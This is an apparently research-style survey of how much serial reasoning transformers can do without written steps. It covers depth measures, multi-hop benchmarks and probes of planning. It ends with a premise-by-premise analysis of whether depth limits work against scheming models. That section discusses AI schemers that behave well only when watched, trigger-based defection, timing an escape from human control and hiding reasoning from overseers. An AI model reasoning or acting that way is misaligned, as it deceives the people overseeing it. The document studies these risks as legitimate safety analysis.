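Repeated squaring is the weakest of these examples. The primes were below 1,000, so the shortcut from the time-lock puzzle replaces any number of squarings with nine squarings and a few multiplications. The transformers without written steps struggled with this task, but that shows only that training did not find the shortcut.

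### Continuous thought

To write a token, a model reduces its final vector to one choice from its vocabulary. In a chain of continuous thought, it instead appends the vector itself to its input and runs again. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes this method on a task in which the model is given a directed graph, a root and two other nodes, and must identify which of the two is reachable from the root.

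A written token names only one node, but a vector can represent several at once as a sum of their individual vectors, so one continuous step can extend many routes by one edge. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a model trained to search with written tokens learns depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before going back to try another. The paper contrasts this with an earlier proof that two-layer transformers with continuous thought learn to keep many routes in superposition.

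A continuous search can take far fewer steps than a depth-first search. Suppose every node of a tree leads to three others and the goal is five edges from the root. Depth-first search may visit nearly all of the 363 nodes up to five edges below the root before it finds the goal. A continuous search still advances only one edge per step, but it can reach the goal in five steps if its vectors are long enough to keep that many nodes distinct.

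Looping also avoids reducing vectors to tokens. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any computation that a deterministic chain of thought can, using the same number of iterations. Under standard conjectures, a looped transformer with a logarithmic number of iterations can solve problems that a chain of thought of that length can't. Neither looping nor continuous thought produces intermediate steps that a person could read as text.

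## Measured depth and measured planning in trained networks

In theory, a transformer with 60 layers can follow a chain of 60 hops if it takes one hop per layer, or about a billion if every two layers double the distance. Language models have fallen far short of both figures in tests. In a test from January 2026, the best model answered only about a third of the questions that required three hops between memorized facts and almost none that required four, even though a forward pass contains thousands of sequential arithmetic steps.

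### Opaque serial depth

The simplest way to measure depth is to count layers. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading language models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Over the same period, developers increased the reasoning models do per question by a factor of 10,000.

Layers are hard to compare, however, because some architectures do much more work per layer than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count circuit levels instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 1,000 forward passes, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so the model's opaque serial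 depth is that of a single pass, however much it writes.

The depth of a pass is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Finding this circuit is probably intractable for a large network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore calculate the depth of the circuit formed by the network's own operations, which is an upper bound on the depth of the pass. They count levels as they did for the small network of depth nine. The table shows their bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

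| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | Upper bound at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Making the text 1,000 times as long adds only about 80 levels to the circuit depth of the smallest model and 200 to that of the largest. The smallest model has 26 layers of about 170 levels each. A level is a single operation on one or two numbers, so the 170 levels in a layer may amount to one step of reasoning or none.

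Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates these bounds automatically, though its figures for Gemma 3 are nearly 30% higher than those they calculated by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks and so uses 11 billion parameters per token. The program gives this model a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that the mixture design probably reduces depth. But the mixture model has only 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for more than half of the difference.

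Because the measure takes the minimum over all circuits, a network that works through a long chain of reasoning could still count as shallow, since some polynomial-size circuit might compute the same function by an unrealistic shortcut. The size limit excludes complete lookup tables, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other such shortcuts may exist. For decisions about real systems, they suggest considering only circuits that experts judge to be natural. They also have no formal definition of "readable", so someone has to decide which intermediate results count as readable.

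### A fixed limit on the number of gates

A polynomial size limit makes sense only for a family of networks of increasing size. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a version of the limit in 2026 that works for a single network. It allows circuits of up to 10^26 gates, each able to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Redwood estimates that this is about a million times as many gates as current frontier models need. The limit still excludes lookup tables for all but the shortest prompts. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, there are about 5 × 10^21 possible prompts of four tokens and more than 10^27 of five.

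For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ tokens⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values in each token's vector. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160, when it processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the width adds 240 levels, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

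Under these rules, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Much of the difference comes from the gates. Redwood's gates can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply an activation function in one level, while the simpler gates need three levels. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules.

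Redwood reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing at its historical rate, depth will double only every three to four years.

Some of this depth is of little use for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 levels come from a routine that repeatedly rescales groups of just 16 numbers, and Redwood considers counting them a flaw in its definition. Vegesna and Dahal also note that many transformer layers typically contribute very little to a model's output. On the other hand, Redwood counts written reasoning as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish, so a model's reasoning may be hard to follow even when its measured depth is low.

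### Loops and latent reasoning

Changing the architecture can raise depth much faster than adding layers. Running all the layers k times before each token multiplies the depth by k. Continuous thought, in which the model feeds its final vector back in instead of a token, multiplies the depth by the number of thoughts. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, the 60-layer model above would have a depth of about 5 million.

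Other kinds of recurrence add less depth than continuous thoughts. In some networks, each layer passes a vector to the same layer at the next token. A chain of operations can then move on to the next token or up to the next layer, but not back down. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the chain passes through at most about 1,060 blocks, compared with 60,000 for 1,000 continuous thoughts. Mamba, a state-space model, adds even less because its state updates are linear, so the extra depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

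More available depth doesn't guarantee better reasoning. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that carries the output of its whole decoder forward to the next token, so the chain of sequential computation lengthens with every token it reads or writes. Zhang notes that this has not yet been shown to improve reasoning.

A much smaller network does benefit from very long chains. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) presents a looped network with 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of the puzzles in a hard Sudoku benchmark and keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. In other looped transformers, extra loops could make answers worse, because noisy updates overwrote correct deductions and sometimes undid finished solutions. The new network learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each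 update to apply.

Some frontier models may use looping too. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that OpenAI used the technique in part of its Astra model, and that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Redwood reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood thinks the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

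### Questions answered without written steps

To find out how many steps a model can do in its forward pass, researchers ask it questions that require several steps and make it answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) builds such questions from facts that models already know. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. This takes two hops, since technetium is element 43 and George de Hevesy won the prize in 1943. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

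Greenblatt chose facts unlikely to appear together in training data and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. In some runs, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
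| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as from two to three, it would have answered about 19% correctly. The sharper drop could mean that the model runs out of layers, but four-hop questions also combine more kinds of facts. The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned invisibly.

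Like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems, the filler gives the model more places to compute in parallel without adding layers. It nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three hops, so the number of layers can't have been the only limit on the model's performance.

Greenblatt also compared serial and parallel work. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. The model can look up both facts in parallel and then add them. In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires another lookup after the addition. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra serial step made a much larger difference than the difficulty of the added fact would suggest, since both models surely know the elements.

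However, Opus 4.5 did much better when Greenblatt supplied the facts in the prompt, with a table for each hop and the question and tables repeated. It answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for four lookups in a row, so its trouble with remembered facts must have another cause.

### Two hops in networks with many layers

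The likely cause is where a network stores its facts. Suppose it stores a fact in layer 10 but doesn't determine that it needs this fact until layer 20. The computation can't go back to layer 10, so the network needs a second copy of the fact after layer 20. Training on ordinary text may do little to produce that copy.

Training experiments fit this explanation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate one, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have memorized the combined answers.

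*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models generalize reliably when the second hop resembles those in the two-hop questions they trained on, but fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. As a remedy, the paper proposes looping, in which the network runs the same layers again so that a fact stored only once can be used on either hop.

The ability to combine facts also appears late in ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on people's birth years. Every model answered at least 99.1% of direct questions correctly. But most stayed near random guessing when the question identified the person only through another person's details, so that the model first had to work out who was meant. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500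 tokens of background text came first. The paper predicts that three hops will require even larger runs. In theory, transformers need only a few layers for two hops, so these models were almost certainly deep enough but lacked the training to use their layers in this way.

### Arithmetic without written steps

Arithmetic relies less on stored facts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...*, asked models to evaluate expressions with five to seven operations. One expression has the form (77 + 56) − (−65 − (q × −68)), where q is −35 × 23 divided by 30 and rounded down. Working from the inside out takes five sequential steps, which give −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 2,034. The sixth operation, 77 + 56, can happen alongside any of the first four.

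Opus 4.5 got 46.2% of these problems right when it saw each problem once, 55.1% with two copies of the problem, and 59.9% with five. Forty copies also gave 59.9%, so the additional space for parallel work brought no further improvement. The second copy probably helps partly because all its tokens can attend to the entire first copy, whereas the opening tokens of the first copy can't attend to the rest of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53.2% to 68.3% with ten copies, while GPT-4 stayed at about 11%.

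On easy competition mathematics, repeating the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The model solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimate, would take a strong high school competitor three to four minutes. Greenblatt cautions that repetition may help only with the arithmetic, even on problems where people would find another part harder.

These scores show that recent models manage several dependent steps more often than older ones, even though the number of layers has hardly changed since GPT-3. The scores don't translate directly into a number of serial steps, because a model may have memorized the products of small numbers and can use approximate methods that people don't.

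### Look-ahead in games and learned search

Researchers can also look for plans inside a network. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines search with a neural network, but the network can choose strong moves in one pass, without search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and five colleagues studied a 15-layer version that treats each square of the board as a token. They trained a probe, a small model that reads information from the network's internal vectors, to predict the player's second move from the current position, the one after the opponent's reply. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe was right 92% of the time.

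The network also uses this information. When Jenner and colleagues overwrote the vectors on the square where that later move would land, the network's choice of its first move often became much worse. Overwriting most other squares had far less effect. In 2025, Diogo Cruz found signs that the network takes account of moves up to seven ahead in some positions. These results come from puzzles with forced sequences, so they don't show that the network searches this far in ordinary positions.

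In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and planning matters because one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that repeats its layers several times before each move. It solved more levels when given extra repetitions before moving. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later found that a network of this kind learned to gain time on hard levels by walking in circles. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues read the network's planned routes for the boxes from its internal vectors. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network repeated its layers, and editing the vectors changed what the agent did. This network seems to need more serial computation for longer plans because it extends its routes a little at a time, although a circuit could instead double their length at each step.

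In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned about a line ahead when it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before it began the second line, the model activated candidates for that line's last word, such as "rabbit", and then chose words that led to the planned ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Small transformers can learn the doubling method for graph search. In 2024, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained them to find paths and then examined how they did it. For each node, the networks stored the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets into larger ones, so the number of nodes searched could grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the networks learned this only with carefully chosen training examples. As the graphs grew, training failed more often, and adding parameters didn't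 solve the problem.

### Depth against width

The humanoid experiment that Liu and colleagues cite in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* comes from a 2025 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues. Their agents receive no rewards or demonstrations. They explore a simulated world, learn which states tend to follow which, and then try to reach goals that the experimenters set. Networks with eight layers of 256 neurons did better than networks with four layers of 4,096, even though they have only about a hundredth as many weights between their hidden layers (fewer than half a million, compared with about 50 million).

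Vegesna and Dahal report that the agents in this study kept gaining new abilities up to 1,024 layers. Their own language models, trained on a billion tokens, improved up to 128 layers at a fixed width. A deeper model of the same width also has more weights, so this result alone doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. They also compared models by training compute and found that greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10^20 operations. They extrapolated across six orders of magnitude to get their figure of 3.1 times at 10^26 operations.

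Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks do better because they explore better and so collect more useful experience. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. The deep learner did better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped with both exploration and learning from a given set of experience. The experiment doesn't show whether the shallow network couldn't represent a better policy or training failed to find one.

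### What is possible and what training finds

A network that succeeds on new inputs must have enough depth for inputs of that kind, but a network that fails may have enough depth and have been trained poorly. For example, the transformers struggled with repeated squaring modulo a small prime even though that task has a short solution, and the models that failed at two hops had many more layers than two hops require.

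A change in training can let a network solve problems it previously failed on, without adding layers. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to use continuous thoughts on parity, graph reachability and adding long numbers. Training directly on the hardest problems can get stuck, so they raised the difficulty in stages. The networks learned useful intermediate thoughts from the final answers alone, and did at least as well as networks trained with examples of the intermediate steps.

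A more direct way to test whether a shallow network can do a deep network's job is to train it to copy the deep network's outputs. Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana did this for speech recognition in 2014. Shallow networks trained on the original labels did worse than deep ones, but shallow networks trained to copy came close to the deep networks' accuracy, in some cases with the same number of parameters. The shallow networks could therefore represent a good solution that ordinary training hadn't found. When Gregor Urban, Caruana and colleagues repeated the test on image recognition in 2016, the copies could be shallower than the original but still needed several convolutional layers to match its accuracy. A similar test on the humanoid task would train a four-layer network to copy an eight-layer one. If the copy succeeded, four layers would be enough to carry out the policy, even though a four-layer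 network hadn't learned it without copying.

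## Does instrumental reasoning need depth? The argument premise by premise

Training often doesn't teach a network a multi-step computation that it has enough layers to perform. If long chains of reasoning are hard to learn, training may favor policies that need shorter ones. Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer emails. One policy sorts them correctly. Another pursues a distant goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips made. It also sorts emails correctly, because the company is more likely to deploy a model that does well in training, and a deployed model can get more paperclips made. The two policies give the same answers during training, but the second seems to need extra reasoning to reach them. Writers on AI safety call a model a schemer if it does well in training in order to gain power later.

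The argument that depth works against such policies has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To pursue a distant goal, a policy must work out at run time which action serves that goal.
2. Working this out means solving a planning problem with k steps.
3. At any feasible size, a network needs depth that grows with k to solve such problems.
4. Depth is scarce in a trained network, or training penalizes it.
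5. Therefore, training favors policies that act directly over policies that reason from a distant goal.

### Earlier versions

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", which pursues its own goals and solves the problem only as a means to them. His intuition was that it can't, because if a daemon uses complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. He expected this to be hard to prove, because the parts of a daemon's computation may be tangled together or even cryptographically scrambled. In that case, no efficient procedure could turn the daemon's circuit into the smaller one, so a proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. Training might fail to find the smaller circuit for the same reason.

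Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, pointed out that a model that will misbehave after training also needs computation to keep checking whether training is over. He still argued that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. For some tasks, such as classifying an image with the help of labeled examples in the input, the smallest circuit may contain a procedure that learns a model from the examples. That procedure would be fast, but the models it finds need not be. It might pick the simplest model that does well, and that model might be deceptive. Hubinger assumes that the learning inside the circuit produces a deceptive model on at least one task.

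Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three things a schemer may have to work out: that doing well in training serves its goal, whether the time has come to escape human control, and how to avoid getting caught if it sabotages anything in the meantime. Researchers call the computation this reasoning requires a speed cost. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of the debate, describes the hope that a strong penalty on computation might "squeeze out" the thinking that deception requires, and gives Hubinger's counterexample as a rebuttal.

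Christiano and Hubinger write mainly about circuit size or a program's total running time. Carlsmith comes closest to an argument about depth, because he counts the serial steps in a forward pass.

### Conclusions already in the weights

The first premise requires the policy to derive its action afresh each time, but a network can store a conclusion and reuse it. If its weights contain the rule "behave well when watched", it only has to detect that someone is watching, not work out again why good behavior serves its goal. The length of the original derivation therefore adds nothing to the depth a forward pass needs.

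Training allows a far longer derivation than a forward pass does, because each weight update starts from the result of the one before. A million updates to a 100-layer network, each with one forward and one backward pass, go through 200 million layers in sequence. Like a non-uniform circuit, a trained network can store the result of a long computation, at least for the situations its training covered.

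A model might not need to derive the rule. Training can strengthen it because good behavior earns reward whenever someone is checking. A model may also read the conclusion somewhere. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 could already explain deceptive alignment, another name for this kind of scheming, when he asked.

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), makes the choice between storing and deriving explicit by comparing three programs:

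- The honest program stores an approximate description of what training rewards and acts on it.
- The slow deceptive program stores only a simple goal of its own. In every episode, it has to work out again that it should satisfy the training process, and what that requires.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. It switches to its own goal when the test succeeds.

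The post argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it again, because a search has to consider and reject other candidates. It acknowledges that this intuition is vague. If it is right, training should favor the honest program over the slow deceptive one. But it should also favor the fast deceptive program over the slow one, and the honest program's only remaining advantage over the fast one is that it doesn't need the test or the second goal.

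Such a test can be very shallow. In Christiano's example, a model misbehaves only once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Finding the factors is extremely hard, but to recognize them the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the product with RSA-2048, which majority circuits can do in constant depth. Carlsmith points out that a schemer that waits for such an obvious signal may act too late, after it has already helped people defend themselves against a takeover.

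Storing the conclusion may also stop a model from being a schemer. Carlsmith suggests that once a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" produces good behavior by itself, training may keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then not need the extra depth, but it would no longer be reasoning from a distant goal. It could still be unsafe, because it might follow the rule "behave well when watched" instead of "behave well," which would allow it to behave badly when nobody is watching. A network can follow either rule without a long chain of reasoning.

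### When stored rules run out

Stored rules help only in situations they fit. Suppose one of the emails contains a password for the company's servers. The rule "behave well when watched" isn't enough to determine whether the password is a real opportunity or a test, or what the model's overseers would count as good behavior in a task they have never set before. In both cases, a policy with a distant goal has to reason from the goal again.

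Liu and colleagues give a similar example from video prediction. A model that keeps track of every object can predict the next frame by moving each object one step forward. A stored result saves depth only while it is up to date, so a model that loses track of an object that has left the picture has to replay everything that has happened since it last saw that object.

They also interpret recent experiments on reinforcement learning as evidence that language models acquire both shallow heuristics and slower, more general procedures before this training begins. When a model has too little computation, it falls back on the heuristics, which are fast but brittle. On this account, a network that relies on stored rules to save depth makes errors in unfamiliar situations.

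Commenters on Hubinger's post also argued mainly about how much a network can store. One asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the finished policy directly. In a predictable environment, the commenter argued, it would need to store only the actions along a single best path. Hubinger gave the example of finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are so many of these functions that a table of answers would be enormous, while a short procedure that keeps moving downhill works for all of them. The commenter agreed that a complete table would be too large, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to be faster than a general search.

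Storing conclusions is more plausible in environments where a few of them cover most cases, and deriving them afresh is more plausible where cases vary too much. The conclusion that good behavior during training serves almost any distant goal is easy to store because it hardly varies. What counts as good behavior varies a great deal, but the direct policy has to work that out too.

Memory outside the weights weakens the first premise further. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that can save vectors, then later read them, process them and save the results. The amount of hidden serial computation behind a saved item can then grow without limit, even if each forward pass is shallow. The anonymous post also concedes that a speed penalty may become ineffective if a model has memory that persists between episodes, because the computation needed for a thought is then spread over all the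 episodes that use it.

### Long plans with short derivations

A plan can run for years even though the reasoning behind its first step is short. Someone who hopes to buy a house in ten years can decide to save money this month without planning each of the next 120 months. The same may be true of scheming. On what Carlsmith calls the "scheming is easy" story, the model only has to notice that it will achieve more if training leaves its goal alone and it gains power later, and that doing well in training is how to make this happen. As with the binary counter, the depth this takes depends on the number of inferences, not the number of actions in the plan.

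Deciding when to act may be harder. Carlsmith compares it to deciding whether to start a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, constantly set traps and control much of the information people receive. A schemer that waits too long gives people time to get AI under control. One that spends too much effort looking for an opportunity does worse at its task, and training will correct it. Deciding when to act means planning against an opponent, which is P-complete even when the input lists every state.

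But P-completeness guarantees only that some instances are hard. The instances that come up in practice may be easy, and a model may not need the best plan. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing serial problems with coarser ones. For example, an agent could estimate its rewards over a limited number of steps instead of the whole future, which caps the depth of the calculation.

Unless NC equals P, even a rough approximation is hard to parallelize in the circuit environments of Liu and colleagues, though these environments are too artificial to show much about everyday plans. But worst cases matter more when someone chooses them on purpose. An overseer who designs tests will look for situations that a model can't easily tell apart from real opportunities, and a shortcut that works on typical cases may fail on these. The second premise is therefore more convincing for a model that a skilled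 overseer is testing than for one that only has to recognize that good behavior benefits it.

The direct policy may have to plan too. If the task is to play chess or book a complicated trip, training has to produce a planner whatever the model's goal is. All three programs in the anonymous post use the same search routine. The relevant quantity is the additional depth that the distant goal requires, which may be small even when the total depth is large.

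### How fast the depth has to grow

The third premise holds in some form for every kind of environment below, but the growth rate of the depth and the strength of the evidence differ greatly from one to another. The depths are for circuits of polynomial size, and n is the length of the input.

| What the policy plans in | Depth for k steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A list of states, where actions have certain results | Roughly log k | Proof, for AND, OR and NOT gates |
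| A list of states, with chance or an opponent | More than any power of log n in the worst case | Assumes that NC and P differ |
| Variables and rules, under a fixed policy | Almost proportional to k in the worst case | Assumes that some computations have no polynomial speedup |
| A black box with too many states to query | k rounds of queries | Proof |

The argument is strongest if depth grows in proportion to k. A ten-step derivation would then take ten rounds, compared with four if depth grows logarithmically.

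When a model reasons about its own training, the closest match is a planning problem described by variables and rules. The model's weights already describe much of how the world works, so the problem is not a black box, but the model cannot list every state of the world. For problems described this way, the claim that depth must grow almost in proportion to k rests on a conjecture about worst cases. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns what happens as k increases and gives no minimum depth for a particular chain of ten inferences.

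However, nobody knows a general shortcut for environments described by variables, and a trained network may not use the shortcuts that exist. Some small transformers learned to search a graph by doubling, but the network that plays Sokoban extends its routes a little at a time. If most learned planners work like the Sokoban network, depth could grow in proportion to the number of steps in practice, even where theory allows much slower growth. The premise would then be a claim about training and would need support from experiments rather than proofs.

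### Whether depth is scarce

Some experiments suggest that training tends to produce shallow solutions. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that sort examples into classes. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the classes can be separated by assigning each example to the class whose average vector at that layer is nearest. They found that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, produces networks with a small effective depth. When they gave more of the examples random labels, the effective depth rose.

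So training uses more depth only when the data require it. The data don't require a schemer's extra reasoning, because the direct policy gives the same answers without it. Such a preference would count against scheming. But sorting examples into classes is very different from planning, so a preference for separating classes early may not carry over to planning.

Large language models seem to have more layers than they need. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B while it processed math problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did, while skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less and hardly affected the processing of later tokens. The layers in the second half still matter for the current token, but they mostly adjust the probabilities of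 an answer that earlier layers have begun to form.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers for harder math problems or for questions with more hops. When they compared a shallow model with a deeper one trained separately, layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to the Qwen-2.5 family, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but the share they used stayed about the same. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use a larger share than the models they came from, which suggests that they reason better because they write more, not because each forward pass uses more layers.

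The number of spare layers depends heavily on how effective depth is measured. Hu and colleagues tested one 64-layer model on language understanding. They got an effective depth of 44 layers from the point where layers switch from erasing information to reinforcing it, and 61 and 62 from two measures based on how early the final answer appears. The model therefore has 20 spare layers by the first measure and only two or three by the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. By one of them, a small model's effective depth is near the bottom of the network on grade-school math and near the top on competition math.

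A schemer has to decide how to behave before it works out its answer, so spare layers at the end of the network make the extra reasoning easier only if the rest of the computation can move into them and free up earlier layers. The deeper models may have some room for this, if they do spread the same work over more layers.

The same findings can also support the fourth premise. If models don't use their later layers even for questions with several hops, training may have trouble building long computations. Csordás and colleagues describe one possible reason. Each layer adds its output to a running total that grows from layer to layer, so a later layer needs larger weights to have the same influence as an earlier one. Most training includes weight decay, which discourages large weights. A computation that depends on the later layers can therefore be hard to learn even when a network has many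 unused layers.

Ordinary training doesn't penalize depth directly. As the anonymous post observes, a network runs through a fixed number of layers whatever it computes, so a forward pass takes equally long with or without the extra reasoning. The pressure to save depth comes from developers, who have limited compute. If they run the same layers twice as often for each example, they can train on only half as many examples. The post recommends starting with few repetitions and adding more only until the model does its task well, so that a program that needs extra time to derive its strategy never has that time.

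Depth limits only the reasoning that a model doesn't write out, because each written token allows another forward pass. This matters for scheming because overseers may read the text. Carlsmith mentions requiring models to plan in human-readable text as one way to make scheming harder.

### Size and depth as separate penalties

Size, depth and running time are different measures, though arguments about speed often treat them as the same. The anonymous post distinguishes four biases that training could have, toward programs with short descriptions, programs that take few steps, circuits with few gates or circuits with little depth. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* adds that which program is fastest depends on the type of machine and, for example, on how many tapes a Turing machine has.

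One policy can need a smaller circuit than another but a deeper one. Suppose the right action depends on the value of one of 20 yes-or-no variables after 1,000 steps, and updating a variable takes four gates in three levels. The direct policy stores the right action for every situation, while the other policy predicts the variable's value each time and chooses accordingly.

| Policy | Gates | Levels | Which penalty favors it |
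|---|---|---|---|
| Stores an action for every situation | Up to 1,048,577 | 2 | A penalty on depth |
| Works out the action each time | 80,000 | 3,000 | A penalty on size |

With ten variables, the table needs at most 1,025 gates and the prediction needs 40,000, so both penalties favor the stored policy. The table remains smaller up to 15 variables. Beyond that, a penalty on size favors the policy that reasons, and does so more strongly as the number of situations grows.

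Christiano's example is different because the daemon's reasoning always ends in the same answer. Replacing that reasoning with "yes" removes both gates and levels, so a penalty on either one favors the replacement. The two penalties conflict only when the right conclusion changes from case to case. Stored rules fail in those same cases, so a policy with a distant goal has to reason afresh. A penalty on size could then favor reasoning that a penalty on depth discourages.

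Some of the evidence in this debate concerns only model size. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, accepts that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones. But it argues that developers are unlikely to exploit this, because pushing models to use less computation would make them perform worse. One of Hubinger's reasons is double descent. As a model grows, its errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak around the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then fall again. The smallest model that fits the data is therefore near this peak. According to Carlsmith, Rohin Shah objected that current models don't fit all their training data. The double descent experiment also varies only a model's size, so it doesn't show that a preference for shallow computations within a large network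 would hurt performance as much.

We also can't rely on training to find the smallest circuit. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* points out that a fast method for finding minimal circuits would break standard cryptography, because it would imply that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) don't exist. So even if the smallest circuit for a task never reasons from a distant goal, training may produce a larger one that does.

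### How large the advantage is

If all four premises are true, training still has to be sensitive enough for the difference to matter. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the reasoning that leads a schemer to do well in training takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the total before work on the task begins. The main advantage he sees for schemers is that their goals can be simpler, but he estimates that this saves at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts schemers more than the simpler goal helps them.

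The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how training trades one for the other. The depth used also depends on what counts as a step. If each inference takes a whole layer in a model with 100 layers, ten inferences use 10% of the depth, a hundred times Carlsmith's figure. Current models may not manage ten, given their scores on four-hop questions. But if the conclusion is already in the weights, reaching it may take almost no extra depth. Carlsmith adds that his estimate might not apply to a model that can do some of the extra reasoning in parallel with its ordinary work.

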